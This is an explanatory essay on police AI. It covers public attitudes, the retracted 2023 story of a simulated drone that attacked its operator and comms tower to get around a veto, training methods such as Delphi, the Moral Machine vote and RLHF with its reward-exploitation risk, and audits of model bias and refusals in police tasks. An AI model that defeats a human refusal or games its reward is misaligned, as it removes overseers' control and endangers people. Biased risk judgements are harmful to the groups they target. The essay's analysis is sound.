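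If these findings carry over to policing, the patrol machine's manufacturer would mainly need to convince people that it shoots fewer innocent people than officers do. There are good reasons to doubt that they carry over completely. The village in the story is far away, whereas a police machine would patrol the respondent's own street. The commander has already decided to attack, so both choices involve killing someone, but an officer can often wait or talk. Police also have a duty to protect the suspect. The findings suggest that most people would want a human to decide whether to shoot, and that some would change their minds if they believed the machine made fewer mistakes. The Morning Consult result does not show that 79% of Americans oppose armed police robots.

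### The drone that never killed its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on the future of air combat in London in 2023. The society published a summary of his talk, which Willison (2023), a programmer, quoted on his blog on 1 June. The summary described a simulated test in which an AI drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final yes or no. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred result, and when the human said no, the drone treated him as an obstacle and attacked him. According to PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, Hamilton added that after further training taught the drone not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower he used.

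None of this had happened, even in a simulation. On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek, who also said there had been no such simulation.

By then the story had spread widely. The society itself had put the talk under the heading "Is Skynet here already?", as the aviation blog Fear of Landing notes in *Be Nice to Your Drone*. Skynet is the military AI in the *Terminator* films that tries to wipe out humanity. The War Zone made the same comparison in its headline, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator in Air Force Test*. Vice then published *AI Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*. A screenshot of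 the society's summary circulated on Twitter, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*.

The War Zone and Vice both added the retraction to their articles, but the web address of the Vice article still includes the words "goes rogue". The first version probably spread so widely because it came from an officer whose job was testing military AI, fitted in a screenshot, and had a plot readers already knew. The correction was duller and arrived after people had shared the original.

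In his correction, Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Stratton and Kehrt, writing for the military news outlet The War Horse, note that his comments didn't rule out the possibility.

As a thought experiment, the story describes a real design problem, similar to that of a patrol machine rewarded for closing incidents quickly. If nothing in training rewards the drone for obeying a refusal, every refusal reduces its reward. Forbidding one way around the refusal doesn't rule out the others, which is why the drone in the story moves on to the tower.

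But the story also works only if the drone can fire without permission and the human can merely tell it to stop, a detail that most retellings skip. If the drone had needed a yes before firing, killing the operator or destroying the tower would have left it unable to fire. For a police machine, the equivalent choice is between a gun that stays locked until an officer approves the shot and a gun that fires unless an officer objects in time. Anyone buying such a machine should ask which kind it has, and whether the software could bypass the lock.

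### What the rogue-machine story misses, and what it catches

Policy documents on police AI mostly describe dangers other than a machine that defies its operator. CENTRIC recommends testing systems for bias before and after police buy them, keeping records of their decisions, and having an independent authority that can punish misuse. It also wants whoever supplies or uses the AI to remain responsible for it, and a human to make the final decision wherever a system affects people's liberty, safety or rights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation worries mainly about militarisation. Amnesty International's objection to unpredictable weapons is closer to the popular fear, but it isn't specifically about machines that disobey.

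The public doesn't fully agree with either side, and headlines are a poor guide to what people fear. People in the UK survey cared most about blame, while Americans in the interviews talked about films and racial profiling in the same conversation.

Surveys may also underestimate the fear of rebellion, because researchers seldom ask about it. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, 29 of them about security, in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. They were surprised to find artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans at most kinds of thinking, almost absent from the empirical studies. People usually have this kind of AI in mind when they talk about machines taking over, though a less capable machine could also disobey. CENTRIC's discussion of the risks that people see in police AI covers blame, errors, bias and privacy, but not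 a system that defies the police.

The rogue-machine story is misleading because the man with the phone would most likely die from a plain error or from the AI faithfully copying human answers, and neither involves rebellion. The story also makes remote control look like a complete solution, although the robot that killed a man in Dallas was under human control throughout.

Film comparisons are also easy to dismiss. The Police Executive Research Forum could fairly complain about the RoboCop headlines in San Francisco, and the Air Force could truthfully say it had never run the simulation. But these responses did not address the harder questions of whether police should use robots to kill people at all, in San Francisco's case, and whether a weapon would hold fire when refused permission to strike, in the Air Force's.

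On this second question, the public worries about a problem that much of the policy discussion misses. Bias tests, decision records and compensation help with a machine that makes mistakes or copies bad judgements. A rule that a human must make the final decision helps only if the machine acts on that decision. The drone never existed, but AI agents in other fields have exceeded their instructions, so it isn't safe to assume that a system will respect a veto just because the policy includes one. A department could test this before putting a machine on the street, by having officers refuse permission in staged encounters where firing would be the quickest way for the machine to finish its task.

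The man who feared that a robot would target him "for no particular reason" also had a point. Engineers and courts need to know why a machine fired, but the person it is aiming at cannot tell why, and he is in the same danger whatever the reason.

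## How does a machine learn right and wrong from human answers?

The patrol machine may copy people's bad judgements, depending partly on how its manufacturer turns their answers into behaviour. Researchers have done this by training a model on labelled judgements, by holding a kind of vote, and by asking people which of two outputs they prefer. They developed these methods for everyday manners, self-driving cars and chatbots rather than for police work. With all of them, the machine learns to predict or produce what people would approve of, without any check on whether those people are right.

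### Labelled judgements

One method is to collect people's verdicts on situations, then train a model to give verdicts on new ones. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented one such system, Delphi. They combined existing datasets into 1.7 million judgements about everyday life, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". They also used software to reverse some statements ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others"), so that the training data would include examples to reject.

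Delphi began as a language model that could already answer common-sense questions. In each training step, it predicted the verdicts for a small batch of situations. The training software compared these predictions with the human labels and adjusted the model's 11 billion internal numbers to make the human labels a little more likely. Training took 400,000 of these steps.

Delphi's answers reflect context that a simple rule would miss. Although nobody had written a rule about bears, it labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

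*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi's verdicts matched those of crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) on 92.8% of cases held back from training. GPT-4, a general-purpose model that is now several years old, matched them on 79.5%, but Delphi had the advantage of training on other cases from the same collection.

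This figure measures agreement, so a prejudice that Delphi learned from the crowdworkers wouldn't lower it. Delphi also disagrees with people in about one case in fourteen. That may be tolerable for questions about manners, but a patrol machine could face fourteen people in an hour, and at that rate it would disagree with human judgment about once an hour.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi wrongly rejected 1.3% of them. For groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, the failure rate was about 6%. When the statements said instead that people *should* have the right, the overall failure rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned something about both how the world treats poor people and what most people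 think they are owed, and adding "should" could change which of these it reproduced.

Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi could also make mistakes that humans rarely make, for example when judging "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. After the researchers put Delphi online, visitors quickly got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that the website added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards terms that visitors had to accept.

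Some of the trouble began with the labels. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the first Delphi paper, points out that they mix moral judgements with other kinds. Calling it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, for example, is medical advice. The paper also observes that "should I do my homework?" can be a question about what the speaker wants, what would serve their goals, or what the rules require. "Should the officer fire?" is ambiguous in the same way. One person may answer about the law, another about tactics and a third about what the man deserves, but the model receives all three answers as the same kind of label.

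### Votes

A second method builds a separate model of each person who answered, then combines the models. The best-known example uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked them who should die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million of these choices from 233 countries and territories.

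The website's original purpose was only to describe people's preferences, as one of its creators, Edmond Awad, explained in remarks cited by *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). But Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the same kind of data to make a machine choose. They had about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors, and their system works in four steps:

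1. *Collect comparisons.* Each visitor chooses between pairs of outcomes. The software describes an outcome with 23 numbers, including how many characters die, whether they were crossing legally, and how many are children, doctors or criminals.
2. *Model each person.* The software finds the weights that best explain one visitor's choices. Multiplying an outcome's numbers by these weights and adding them up gives its score for that visitor.
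3. *Average the weights.* This produces one set of weights for everybody.
4. *Choose.* In an emergency, the car picks the available outcome with the highest average score.

Suppose one visitor's weights give a score of 1.0 to saving an ordinary adult and 0.2 to saving a criminal. Noothigattu and colleagues use the bell curve to turn the gap between two scores into a probability, so a gap of 0.8 means that this visitor would save the adult about 79% of the time. The car, however, saves the adult every time if the average score for saving the adult is even slightly higher.

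The researchers proved that, if preferences have this form, most common voting rules would also accept the outcome with the highest average score. The car therefore doesn't need to simulate an election in the split second before a crash. In tests, the averaged model agreed with simulated votes in 98.2% of choices between two outcomes and 95.1% of choices among ten. These figures again measure how faithfully the system copies people, here through a simulated vote.

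The news site The Outline asked one of the researchers, Ariel Procaccia, whom the system would kill. Its article *What would the average human do?* reports that the system would kill one person rather than two, a criminal rather than a non-criminal, and a homeless person rather than someone with a home. Procaccia said the system was a proof of concept and wasn't ready for deployment. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, objected that crowdsourcing makes an AI only as ethical or unethical as the crowd.

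The verdict on criminals reflects the Moral Machine's data. Awad and colleagues measured how often visitors spared each type of character when it appeared alone, compared with an ordinary adult. Of the 18 types, criminals came second to last, below dogs and above cats. The ranking draws on more than direct choices between a criminal and a dog, and the researchers had included criminals mostly to make the scenarios less repetitive. Still, the preference for sparing humans over animals was among the strongest in the study, and it seems mostly not to have extended to criminals.

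A police machine with such a ranking would be especially dangerous for suspects. The game on the website specified who was a criminal, but police spend much of their time with people who are only suspected of a crime. The man with the phone might get a low score because of a label that no court has confirmed.

A designer could remove the "criminal" number, and Noothigattu and colleagues question whether gender or profession should affect who lives. But removing that number may not remove the preference, because the model could partly reconstruct it from other numbers, such as age or sex, if those correlate with how people judge suspects. Noothigattu and colleagues also intended their system to choose only after every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and legal constraints had not determined the choice.

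### Preference training

Chatbots mostly learn from a different kind of answer, a choice between two outputs. In preference training, people called raters pick the better one. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores every output. Developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly.

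The reward model usually relies on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If outputs A and B have scores rA and rB, then:

chance that A is preferred to B = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Here exp(r) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Suppose raters see two plans for the man with the phone, and 70% prefer waiting to firing the Taser. The formula gives 70% when the gap between the plans' scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, where ln is the natural logarithm. A 90% preference gives a gap of about 2.2, and an even split gives zero. Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system uses a slightly different curve for a similar purpose.

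Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score plans that no rater has seen. In the final stage, the main model produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the main model's earlier behaviour, partly because it can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

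The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A high score therefore means only that an output beats the alternatives, which may all be bad. If raters only compared firing the gun with firing the Taser, the machine would learn to prefer the Taser, but not that nearly all the raters would rather have waited.

The gap doesn't measure how much better one option is, either. Noothigattu and colleagues raise this point about a system that uses people's comparisons to prioritise kidney patients. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, that doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable to society. The reward model also gives a 70% preference the same gap of 0.85 whether it comes from a crowd in which everyone is unsure or from two camps that are both certain.

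### How disagreement disappears

Disagreement can disappear even earlier, when someone combines several people's answers into one label. Suppose 60% of people would call a particular shooting acceptable and 40% would not. If a company asks three people at random and keeps the majority's answer, the label will be "acceptable" 64.8% of the time. All three people will say so in 21.6% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and exactly two will in 43.2% (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4).

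Asking more people makes this worse. With 101 raters, the majority calls the shooting acceptable about 98% of the time. The label becomes a more reliable measure of what most people think, but gives less evidence that two in five people object. Over many similar cases, about a third of the labels in a model's training data would conflict with the majority view if they came from panels of three, but almost none would if they came from very large panels.

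Taking a majority vote is a common method. To check Delphi's written verdicts, Jiang and colleagues asked three crowdworkers whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible and took the majority's view. This is reasonable for grading a research system, but it would be a poor way to decide when a police machine may shoot.

The final stage of preference training can also erase disagreement. Suppose the patrol machine starts out equally likely to wait or fire the Taser, and waiting scores 0.85 higher. At the mathematical optimum, the odds that it waits are exp(score gap ÷ penalty weight), where the penalty weight sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With a weight of 1, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as among the raters. With a weight of 0.1, they are about 4,800 to 1, so the machine waits almost every time even though only 70% of raters preferred waiting. That would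 help the man in this example, but if 70% had preferred the Taser, a machine trained with the same low weight would fire it almost every time.

Always following the majority can be reasonable, since few people would want a machine that shoots at random in 40% of cases because 40% of raters would have. But it is better to record how the raters split and decide beforehand how the machine should act on that split. A manufacturer could keep "60% acceptable" as the label and let the machine use a weapon only where at least 95% of raters agree. The 95% threshold would then be a policy choice that a city council could debate, whereas the 50% majority rule is usually adopted without debate.

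### Who answers, and from where

Counting the answers fairly doesn't help if they came from an unrepresentative group. Delphi's judgements came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, and its answers about other cultures were patchy. It correctly described a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also described eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it unclean. The Moral Machine's answers came from people who had internet access and were interested enough to play the game.

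It's less clear how much a better sample would change. Almost half a million Moral Machine visitors filled in a survey about themselves, and Awad and colleagues found that age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices and never reversed a preference. Countries differed more. For example, people in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

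Those results are about imaginary car crashes, which nobody has much experience of. Many people have dealt with the police, though, and their experiences vary a great deal between neighbourhoods. A sample that matches the national population could still include very few people whom the police often stop.

One alternative is to ask a smaller group of people who know more about the decision. Some of the researchers behind the voting system also worked on one for choosing where a Pittsburgh food charity's donations should go. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Moral Machine visitors answered about 14 questions each, which Noothigattu and colleagues admit may be too few. A police version could include officers, residents and people who have been stopped,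 though someone would have to decide how many of each.

Even well-chosen people answer in safety, with time to think and the facts supplied by the story. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports that people's choices depended on the role they took. Passengers leaned towards sacrificing pedestrians, pedestrians leaned the other way, and observers came in between. The paper also reports that the way people reached a decision strongly affected it. Raters are observers, so their answers may match neither the officer's view of an encounter nor the suspect's.

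That may be an advantage, since a calm observer could judge more fairly than a frightened officer. Leaving out uncertainty is harder to defend. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that Moral Machine scenarios omit probabilities and degrees of harm, which are often what police decisions depend on most. A rater who reads that a man "is holding a phone" will tell the machine to wait, and one who reads that he "is holding a gun" may tell it to fire. Neither answer shows what the machine should do when its software estimates a 30% chance that he has a gun.

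Raters can also reward an answer for sounding right. Suppose a machine must explain its plan before acting. One explanation reads, "The subject ignored two lawful commands and raised a dark object consistent with a firearm," and another reads, "I can't tell what he is holding." A rater without the video may prefer the first because it sounds professional, even if the second is more honest. Thousands of such choices would train the machine to write confident reports. Raters could avoid some of this by checking each explanation against the footage, but that takes longer and costs more.

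Finally, the public may want something that the law forbids. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between victims by personal features such as age, but Moral Machine visitors strongly preferred to save the young. Awad and colleagues conclude only that governments should be ready to explain why they haven't followed the public's preference. The same conflict could arise over police force, because the legal test is whether force is necessary to meet a threat, while a rater may be judging whether the man deserved it. If most raters approve of a shock for disobedience, collecting more answers will only teach the machine that view more accurately.

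### Asking for facts produces harsher machines

A manufacturer might try to avoid these problems by asking people only about facts, such as whether a man is holding an object and whether he obeyed an order, and then using a written rule to decide whether to shock him. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this method can make a machine harsher than the people who trained it, even though asking about facts looks more objective than asking whether the man deserves a shock.

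The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments and had 20 people from each of two groups judge every item. One group saw no rule and only said whether each feature was present. The researchers then counted an item as a violation if a person had ticked any of the three banned features. The other group read the rule and said directly whether the item broke it.

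The two methods should have given the same result, since the rule depended only on the features, but the factual answers produced more violations in all four settings. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people who knew they were judging a violation were less likely to say the feature was there.

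Missing context doesn't seem to explain the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues told another group what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes would suit an office or school, but still asked only about features. This group's answers also differed from the direct judgements. The differences tended to be greatest for contentious items, where the people ticking features disagreed. Up to 63% of contentious meals received significantly different verdicts under the two methods.

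Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on both sets of labels. In all four settings, the models trained on factual labels found more violations than people did. Developers may often train models on factual labels because these are cheap and reusable. The researchers strongly suspect that this is standard practice, but say that companies disclose too little to prove it.

For the patrol machine, the equivalent would be to pay people to tag video with "dark object in hand" and "did not obey order", then program the machine to treat the two together as a threat. Some of those people would probably have said no if asked directly whether the man in the same video was a threat. The experiment didn't test this. Judging a large dog in an apartment is very different from judging a man at night, and fear might make direct judgements of people harsher.

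People can also disagree about which set of answers is right. Under a rule against large dogs, those who let a large dog off may simply be applying the rule badly. Leniency can also be unfair, since people may show it mainly to those who resemble them. But a rule about force has to allow for exceptions, such as a man who didn't hear the order, and nobody can list them all in advance. People can take these exceptions into account when asked directly, but not when asked only to tick "did not obey order". The safer course is to ask people the question that the machine will have to answer, and then check their answers for bias.

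### The same act, judged differently

The patrol machine's manufacturer asked people what *the officer* should have done. That question needs care, because people don't judge machines and humans alike. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports two experiments about unavoidable road accidents in which participants judged human drivers' actions as morally better than those of self-driving cars. Making the car seem more human reduced the difference. The first experiment suggested that the difference might depend on whom the driver or car sacrificed, but the larger second experiment didn't confirm this.

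So a model trained on judgements of officers could learn to do things that people would condemn in a machine. These experiments compare how people judge an action afterwards, which isn't quite the same as asking what they want a machine to do. Police work gives another reason to expect different answers for humans and machines. An officer may shoot because he reasonably fears for his life, and a rater may accept that. A machine has no life to protect, so if nobody else is in danger it can wait while a man points a real gun at it. Unless the human answers separate danger to the officer from danger to other people, the machine could learn to use force in self-defence, which makes no sense for a machine.

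People's wishes about machines are not always consistent either. Iyad Rahwan, another of the Moral Machine's creators, had earlier found that most people approve of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but would prefer not to ride in one. Residents might approve of strict police machines in general but object to one on their own street. Asking residents how the machine should treat them personally would be a useful check.

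### The case for human answers

Jiang and colleagues defend teaching a machine with examples of people's judgments, rather than written rules, on two grounds. First, rules conflict, and software that follows them tends to fail in situations the rule writers didn't foresee. For example, "don't lie" conflicts with "don't hurt people you love" when a lie would spare a loved one's feelings. Examples can teach a model which consideration usually matters more, as they did with the bear. Second, a model that learns from many people depends less on the private values of a few engineers, although engineers still choose the people and the questions.

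A related argument is that a crowd can be wiser than its members. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Conitzer and colleagues, which suggests that combining many people's moral views may cancel out individual mistakes. This works if the mistakes are independent. Across thousands of raters, the errors of one who is too harsh because he is tired and another who is too lenient because she misread the story roughly cancel. A prejudice that most raters share remains, however many people the company asks.

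Jiang and colleagues accept this, and take their answer from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed finding moral principles by studying many people's judgements of particular cases. Twenty years later he argued that ethics must "work from both ends", so that principles of justice can also override widely shared judgements. On this view, human answers are evidence about right and wrong, but some of them are unreliable.

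The researchers tried two versions of this with Delphi. For the first, they collected questions that website visitors had asked about race, gender and other sensitive subjects, and paid people to correct the wrong verdicts. Retraining on the corrections cut failures in the human rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. For the second, they added ten written moral principles, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". Software breaks a situation into parts, gets Delphi's verdict on each, adds the verdicts that the principles imply, and looks for the overall judgement with the fewest contradictions. Given "mass genocide for greater good", it can set aside Delphi's approval of "achieve a greater good" because the other verdicts conflict with it.

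This hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi alone on deliberately provocative questions, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones. The gain is modest, but the hybrid also shows which principle or verdict produced its answer, so an investigator could trace a bad decision and an engineer could correct it. AI companies have taken the idea further with chatbots. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", for example, a model compares outputs against a written list of principles, and its choices replace some of those human raters would have made.

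A police machine could use human answers and written rules for different purposes. Human answers could help it recognise that a man with earphones may not have heard an order. A written rule could forbid it to use force for disobedience alone, whatever the raters thought. The rule would be public, so courts and residents could challenge it. Neither would help much if the camera software misidentified a phone as a gun.

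## How have AI models done when tested on police decisions?

AI models have often done poorly in tests on police work. They recommended calling the police about people who were only waiting at a door, left important steps out of answers about procedure, and ranked emergency calls differently when the caller mentioned a person's religion or sex. All of these tests were about advice. Researchers don't seem to have published any test in which they asked a model when an officer or a machine should use force.

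### Knowing the rules

Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, tested how well GPT-4, Gemini and Claude know police procedure. They divided 1,602 Korean National Police Agency manuals into 8,348 entries and wrote 75 questions of the kind an officer might think through before a shift. The models answered without seeing the manuals. Police experts and another language model then judged the answers on a five-point scale.

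Answers taken from the manuals averaged 3.88, compared with 3.06 for Gemini, 2.83 for Claude and 2.69 for GPT-4. Gemini's answers were as readable as those from the manuals (3.84 against 3.80) but much less factual (2.98 against 4.15), so an officer couldn't have spotted the weak ones by how well they were written. Some answers contained no false statements but left out required procedures or didn't warn that an arrest might be unlawful.

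The comparison was somewhat unfair because the models had to answer from memory, while the language model that judged them was given the manual's answer. A police department could let a model look up the manual, which would probably narrow the gap. Lee and colleagues included 13 questions about the first response to an incident and bringing it under control, but they report no separate result on the use of force.

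### No crime, but call the police

A model can get the rules right and still misjudge a person. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) used 928 videos from Ring doorbell cameras in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York. Residents had posted the videos on Ring's neighbourhood app, and each showed one person. Paid annotators saw a theft or break-in, including attempts, in 39.4% of them. The rest showed people doing things like waiting at the door or talking to the resident.

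The researchers gave frames from each video to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In separate prompts, they asked each model whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police, and they ran each prompt three times per video. These were leading models in 2024, but their developers have long since replaced them, so the results don't show how current models would do.

| Model | "Yes" to a crime | "Yes" to calling the police | "Yes" to calling the police when annotators saw no crime |
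|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 44% | 43.0% |

The table leaves out GPT-4's refusals, which made up about 81% of its responses to the police question.

When a model recommended calling the police, it had almost always answered that there was no crime, or given no clear answer. In one video, a visitor was waiting for someone to come to the door. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening, because the person was just standing there looking at some papers, but it still recommended calling the police because the person might be stealing mail. Jain and colleagues call this "norm inconsistency", meaning that a model applies different standards to similar situations.

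In neighbourhoods without a white majority, Claude recommended calling the police in 45.4% of cases with a crime and 45.1% of cases without one, so its advice was useless for telling them apart. It can be sensible to call the police before a crime has happened, and both prompts described "an unfamiliar person near someone's home", which may have made the models more suspicious. But neither point excuses Claude's failure to distinguish between the two kinds of case.

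The doorbell models were harsher when the question called for a verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues found the opposite in people, who were more lenient when they gave a verdict than when they only ticked facts. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that asking a model for an overall judgement will make it more lenient, as it does with people.

The results on neighbourhoods are mixed. When a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police in 64.7% of cases in majority-white neighbourhoods and 51.8% elsewhere, so by that measure victims elsewhere would have got less help. But Jain and colleagues also compared all the videos, allowing for the activity, the time of day, the person's sex and skin tone, and local characteristics such as income. In that comparison, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police where more residents were white.

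Nobody had told the models where the videos came from, so they must have responded to something in the pictures. Gemini was also more likely to use the phrase "casing the property" in neighbourhoods without a white majority, while GPT-4 was more likely to mention delivery workers in majority-white neighbourhoods. None of the models was significantly more likely to recommend calling the police on people with darker skin.

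Darkness outside had a larger and more consistent effect. Other things being equal, models were 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to recommend calling the police if a video was filmed at night. That would count against the man with the phone, who is in a side street at two in the morning. But all the factors together explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in a model's recommendations, and the researchers couldn't identify what explained the rest.

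### Bias in unclear cases

There seems to be no published repeat of the doorbell test on newer models. The closest recent work is about emergency calls. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. This has practical relevance because some US call centres already use AI to sort non-emergency calls, and a survey of 774 centres found that a quarter of dispatch jobs were vacant between 2019 and 2022.

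The researchers wrote 15 calls, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In some pairs, only one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In others, only one described the suspect as a Black man, and the rest changed a man to a woman. Each model ranked every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for 19,800 rankings in all. The five-level scale ran from calls that need no officer to the most urgent emergencies. The researchers told the models to consider only what had happened and whether there was a suspect or immediate danger.

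Guey and colleagues numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and compared the average ranking of the two versions. A difference of 0.2 could mean, for example, that the detail moved one call in five by one level. The difference averaged 0.015 in the six scenarios with violence in progress, such as a stabbing, and 0.207 in the nine less clear scenarios, such as someone loitering. Every difference of half a level or more came from a less clear scenario.

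The direction of the bias also varied between calls. In a call about a man who left a backpack at a subway station, a detail suggesting he was Muslim raised the urgency by an average of 0.385 levels in English, and nine of the eleven models rated the call more urgent. In a call about a man standing near a monument with a backpack, the same kind of detail lowered the average urgency, mostly because Claude and DeepSeek ranked the call much lower.

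Race had a smaller effect overall. In English, the models rated a call about a drunk man harassing people outside a bar as slightly more urgent when the caller described him as Black. But they rated a call from someone being followed home at night 0.22 levels less urgent when the caller described the follower as Black, which could mean a longer wait for help. Guey and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for racial bias, though their data can't confirm it.

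The researchers didn't decide which ranking was correct for each call, so their test can show that a detail changed the answer but not which of the two answers was wrong.

An older test, in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024), came closer to the patrol machine's job. Two models completed a sentence in which a "security patrol officer" rates a person's risk as low, medium or high. The sentence described the person by only one trait, such as a nationality, religion or disability. Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave "high" a probability of at least 50% for people described as Black, Arab, Muslim, Jewish or deaf, among others. Its probabilities for "high" were lowest for Japanese, British and European people. GPT-3.5 put the probability of "high" near zero for almost everyone, but at about 50% for Iraqis.

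The sentence described no behaviour, so nothing could justify rating an Iraqi as riskier than a Briton. The models also had no option to say they couldn't tell. A real patrol system would have video and other information, which might outweigh an association between nationality and risk or might combine with it. These 2024 results are also dated, and Azeem and colleagues describe the task as inherently problematic because a person's identity doesn't cause them to be a security risk.

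### How people do on similar tests

In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues had volunteers play a simple video game in which men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone or wallet. The players had to decide quickly whether to shoot. They were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to decide not to shoot an unarmed man if he was white. When they had less time to decide, they mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men.

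Correll and colleagues later gave the task to police officers, in *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007). The officers' reaction times showed a similar bias, but race affected their final decisions less than it affected civilians'. Training or experience may have helped them override a first impression.

James, James and Vila got a different result in *The Reverse Racism Effect* (2016), which tested 80 patrol officers in realistic video simulations. The officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. They may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching, or because they worried about the consequences of shooting a Black man. The direction of racial bias in people also depends on how the test is set up.

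Human dispatchers also have trouble with unclear calls. Guey and colleagues cite an analysis of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of in-progress incidents and only 83% of the others. They also cite research that found racial bias among human dispatchers, but in the opposite direction from the models' response to the man who followed someone home.

None of this shows whether a model would treat people more fairly than an officer. Jain and colleagues doubt that residents would call the police about harmless visitors as often as Gemini and Claude recommended, but they didn't ask any residents. A fair comparison would give officers and models the same cases, information and time to decide.

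### The same bias in every machine

Even if a model were no more biased than the average officer, copying it into every machine would change how the bias falls on people. Suppose 10 of a city's 100 officers see a young Black man with a phone as a threat. If the police approach such a man ten times, he will meet one of those officers about once, and a colleague on the scene may disagree. If the city replaces the officers with 100 copies of one model, he will meet the bias either every time or never. Adensamer and Klausner call the officers' kind of bias retail and the model's kind wholesale.

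In the dispatch test, the average effect of the changed details was about eight times as large in DeepSeek V3.2, the most biased model, as in Llama 4 Maverick, the least biased. If a city used one model to rank all its emergency calls, its choice of model would determine how much of this bias callers faced.

A good argument on the other side is that bias is easier to measure in a model than in an officer. Guey and colleagues could give a model the same call dozens of times and change a single detail. An officer would soon notice what they were testing and might adjust his answers. The researchers have published their scenarios and software, so a police department could add local examples and test a model before buying it. It could repeat the test after every update, and a successful correction would reach all its machines at once.

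Correcting the bias is harder than measuring it. Jain and colleagues point out that developers have to guess in advance where a bias will appear, so they may find only the ones they expect. Developers have worked hard on bias about skin tone, but the neighbourhood mattered more in the doorbell test. A tester can change "man" to "woman" in a written call, but can't make a street in a video look whiter without also changing its houses, cars and apparent wealth. If Guey and colleagues had tested only in English, they would have measured a gender bias about half as large as the one they found in Mandarin.

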